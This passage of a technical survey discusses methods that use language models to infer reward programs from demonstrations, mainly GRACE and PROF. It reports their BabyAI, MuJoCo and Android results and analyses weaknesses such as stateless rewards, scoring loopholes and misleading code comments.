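The third step matters because the agent may earn reward in a way that doesn't appear in the original data. The search measures a function's quality, or *fitness*, with the discriminator's objective from adversarial IRL, but with the reward program in place of a neural network.

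Sapora and colleagues report that fitness reached 1.0, but this formula can't produce that value because it sums log probabilities, which are never positive. They explain that 1.0 means every expert state gets a higher reward than every negative state, so the reported figure is a ranking accuracy.

They tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of MiniGrid puzzles with written instructions. Eight expert trajectories per level were enough for an accuracy of 1.0 on trajectories that the search hadn't used. Because an episode ends on success, only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as a positive example. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents with PPO on GRACE's rewards and on the true sparse reward, and compared them with GAIL:

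| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| OpenTwoDoors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| OpenDoorLoc | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| PickupLoc | 21% | 0% | 26% |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| One reward for many levels | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE can beat the true reward because its programs also reward partial progress. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's reward model took images as input, while GRACE's programs read the object codes of each square.

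A reward that is accurate on recorded states can still train agents poorly. On the OpenMatchingDoor level, GRACE's accuracy was also 1.0, but agents trained on its reward succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the rewards. One of GRACE's BabyAI programs gives 100 when the agent faces the target object, and otherwise 1 ÷ (1 + distance). An agent that stands next to the target but faces another way earns 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in a 100-step episode, so finishing earns more. If success gave only 10, waiting could earn more than finishing. But both versions rank the states in the same order, and their values under the fitness formula differ by less than 0.0001. The reward amounts in GRACE therefore depend largely on the language model's judgement, whereas Zhou and Li's algorithms inferred only the amounts.

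### Robots and phones

The MuJoCo tests use simulated bodies that learn to move. The table gives average returns under the true reward, over five runs:

| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | Adversarial IRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
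| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

With GPT-4o, GRACE did slightly better than GAIL with 200 trajectories on the first three tasks, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On Humanoid, GRACE did clearly worse. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. They claim that GRACE matches or beats the other methods with less data, but they don't state how many demonstrations it used on MuJoCo. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

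For a more practical test, Sapora and colleagues used recordings of people operating the Clock app on an Android phone, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks. The resulting timer program gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for correct leading digits and 100 for the exact time. To set five minutes, a user types 5, 0, 0, so the first digit brings the reward to 0.2 + 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.43. They report only an average learning curve for how well agents learned these tasks.

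The negative examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. A program that only checked whether the Clock app was open would perfectly separate these recordings from the expert's. To avoid such shortcuts, GRACE lets the language model pick out the expert states that complete the task. GRACE can then treat the remaining expert states as negative examples.

### Rewards without a history

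GRACE defines the reward as a function of the current state alone. Picking up the key and continuing to hold it both end in a state where the agent has the key, so the function can't reward only the pick-up. If it gives 0.2 in every state where the agent holds the key, an agent that holds it for 80 steps receives a total of 16. Unless the state records past events, the function also can't penalise only the first three closings of a door, or cancel earlier rewards as Zhou and Li's ObstructedMaze program does.

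GRACE's prompt lets a program store information during an episode, so the program could count closings. But the fitness formula averages over individual states, so it doesn't directly test whether a program stores the right information. In OpenTwoDoors, the agent has to open two doors in a given order, and GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. Once both doors are open, the grid looks the same whichever was opened first, apart from the agent's position. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a trajectory with the wrong order to the negative examples fixes this, but someone or something has to produce that trajectory first.

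### When more searching makes the reward worse

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, use a single expert trajectory, but they also give the language model a description of the task. The model writes five reward functions. PROF ranks them on recorded data, without running the environment or training an agent. Its score is the average of two shares:

- the share of other recorded trajectories whose return is no higher than the expert's
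- the share of 10,000 noisy copies of the expert's trajectory whose return is lower than the expert's

Both comparisons allow a tolerance of 1%. The model then compares the best function with the worst, explains the difference and writes five new functions.

Agents trained on nine datasets of recorded walking and running scored a total of 725 with PROF's rewards, compared with 692 with the original rewards and 713 with SEABO, which rewards similarity to the expert. PROF had the highest score on five of the nine datasets.

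Agents performed best after one round of revision on the locomotion tasks and two on the maze tasks, then got worse with further rounds. PROF keeps all earlier functions and returns the one with the highest score, so the winning score cannot fall as the search continues. Agents trained on the winning function got worse anyway, as one would expect if the later functions fit chance features of the data. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to limited information and reward hacking, but they ran the whole search only once, so chance may explain part of it.

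The score has a loophole that a long search could find. Suppose a function gives 1 for every step, whatever the agent does, and the expert's trajectory lasts 1,000 steps. With the 1% tolerance, other trajectories count as worse than the expert's if their return is below 1,010. Every trajectory of 1,000 steps, including every noisy copy, has a return of 1,000, so this useless function gets a perfect score, although a language model is unlikely to propose it.

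### What changes when the designer no longer writes the structure

Inferring the whole program saves the designer a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues observe that reward programs replace the problem of predicting rewards with the problems of dividing up the task, designing features and getting reliable access to the state. GRACE uses a language model for the first two but still needs reliable access to the state, and Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code is poorly suited to raw images or sound.

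Prior knowledge still matters, but more of it now comes from the language model's training. To test how much GRACE depends on having seen a task before, Sapora and colleagues designed three new BabyAI levels. Agents rarely or never solved two of them even with the true reward, so those levels aren't very informative. On the third, OpenMatchingDoor, agents did much worse with GRACE's reward than with the true one. GRACE may work better on familiar tasks, but one level isn't enough to tell.

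The symbolic constraint is harder to keep. A condition such as ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 needs a program with one number for picking up the key and another for dropping it, and a rewritten program may have neither. A designer could instead supply a trajectory in which the agent repeatedly picks up and drops the key, and require it to earn less than a trajectory without this behavior. That test covers only one trajectory, whereas the inequality holds however many times the agent repeats the cycle. The designer could also keep part of the program fixed and let the search rewrite only the rest.

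The three approaches also need different data. Zhou and Li's algorithms could fill the holes for Door Key from one demonstration because the sketch already specified which events mattered. GRACE needed eight expert trajectories per BabyAI level, a set of negative examples and a language model's prior knowledge. Shehab and colleagues' proofs rely on logic instead of a language model, but they need the expert's exact policy over many histories.

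Readable code is also less helpful if nobody has checked it. Sapora and colleagues print the program that GRACE produced for Hopper, which mostly adds up weighted state values identified only by number. According to one comment, the program gives a strong bonus when value 0 is negative, as it typically is for the expert. But the terms involving value 0 add up to −2.5 when it is −1 and to −2 when it is +1, so the program penalises the expert's typical sign slightly more. A careful reader can find this error, but someone who trusts the comments will be misled.

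Sapora and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the language model writes most of the program and a small neural network handles a part that is hard to code, such as recognising a cat. The demonstrations would train only that network. The result would again be a sketch, with a network in place of a hole. An algorithm could similarly fit numerical holes after each rewrite of the program, as Xu and colleagues do in FLORA.
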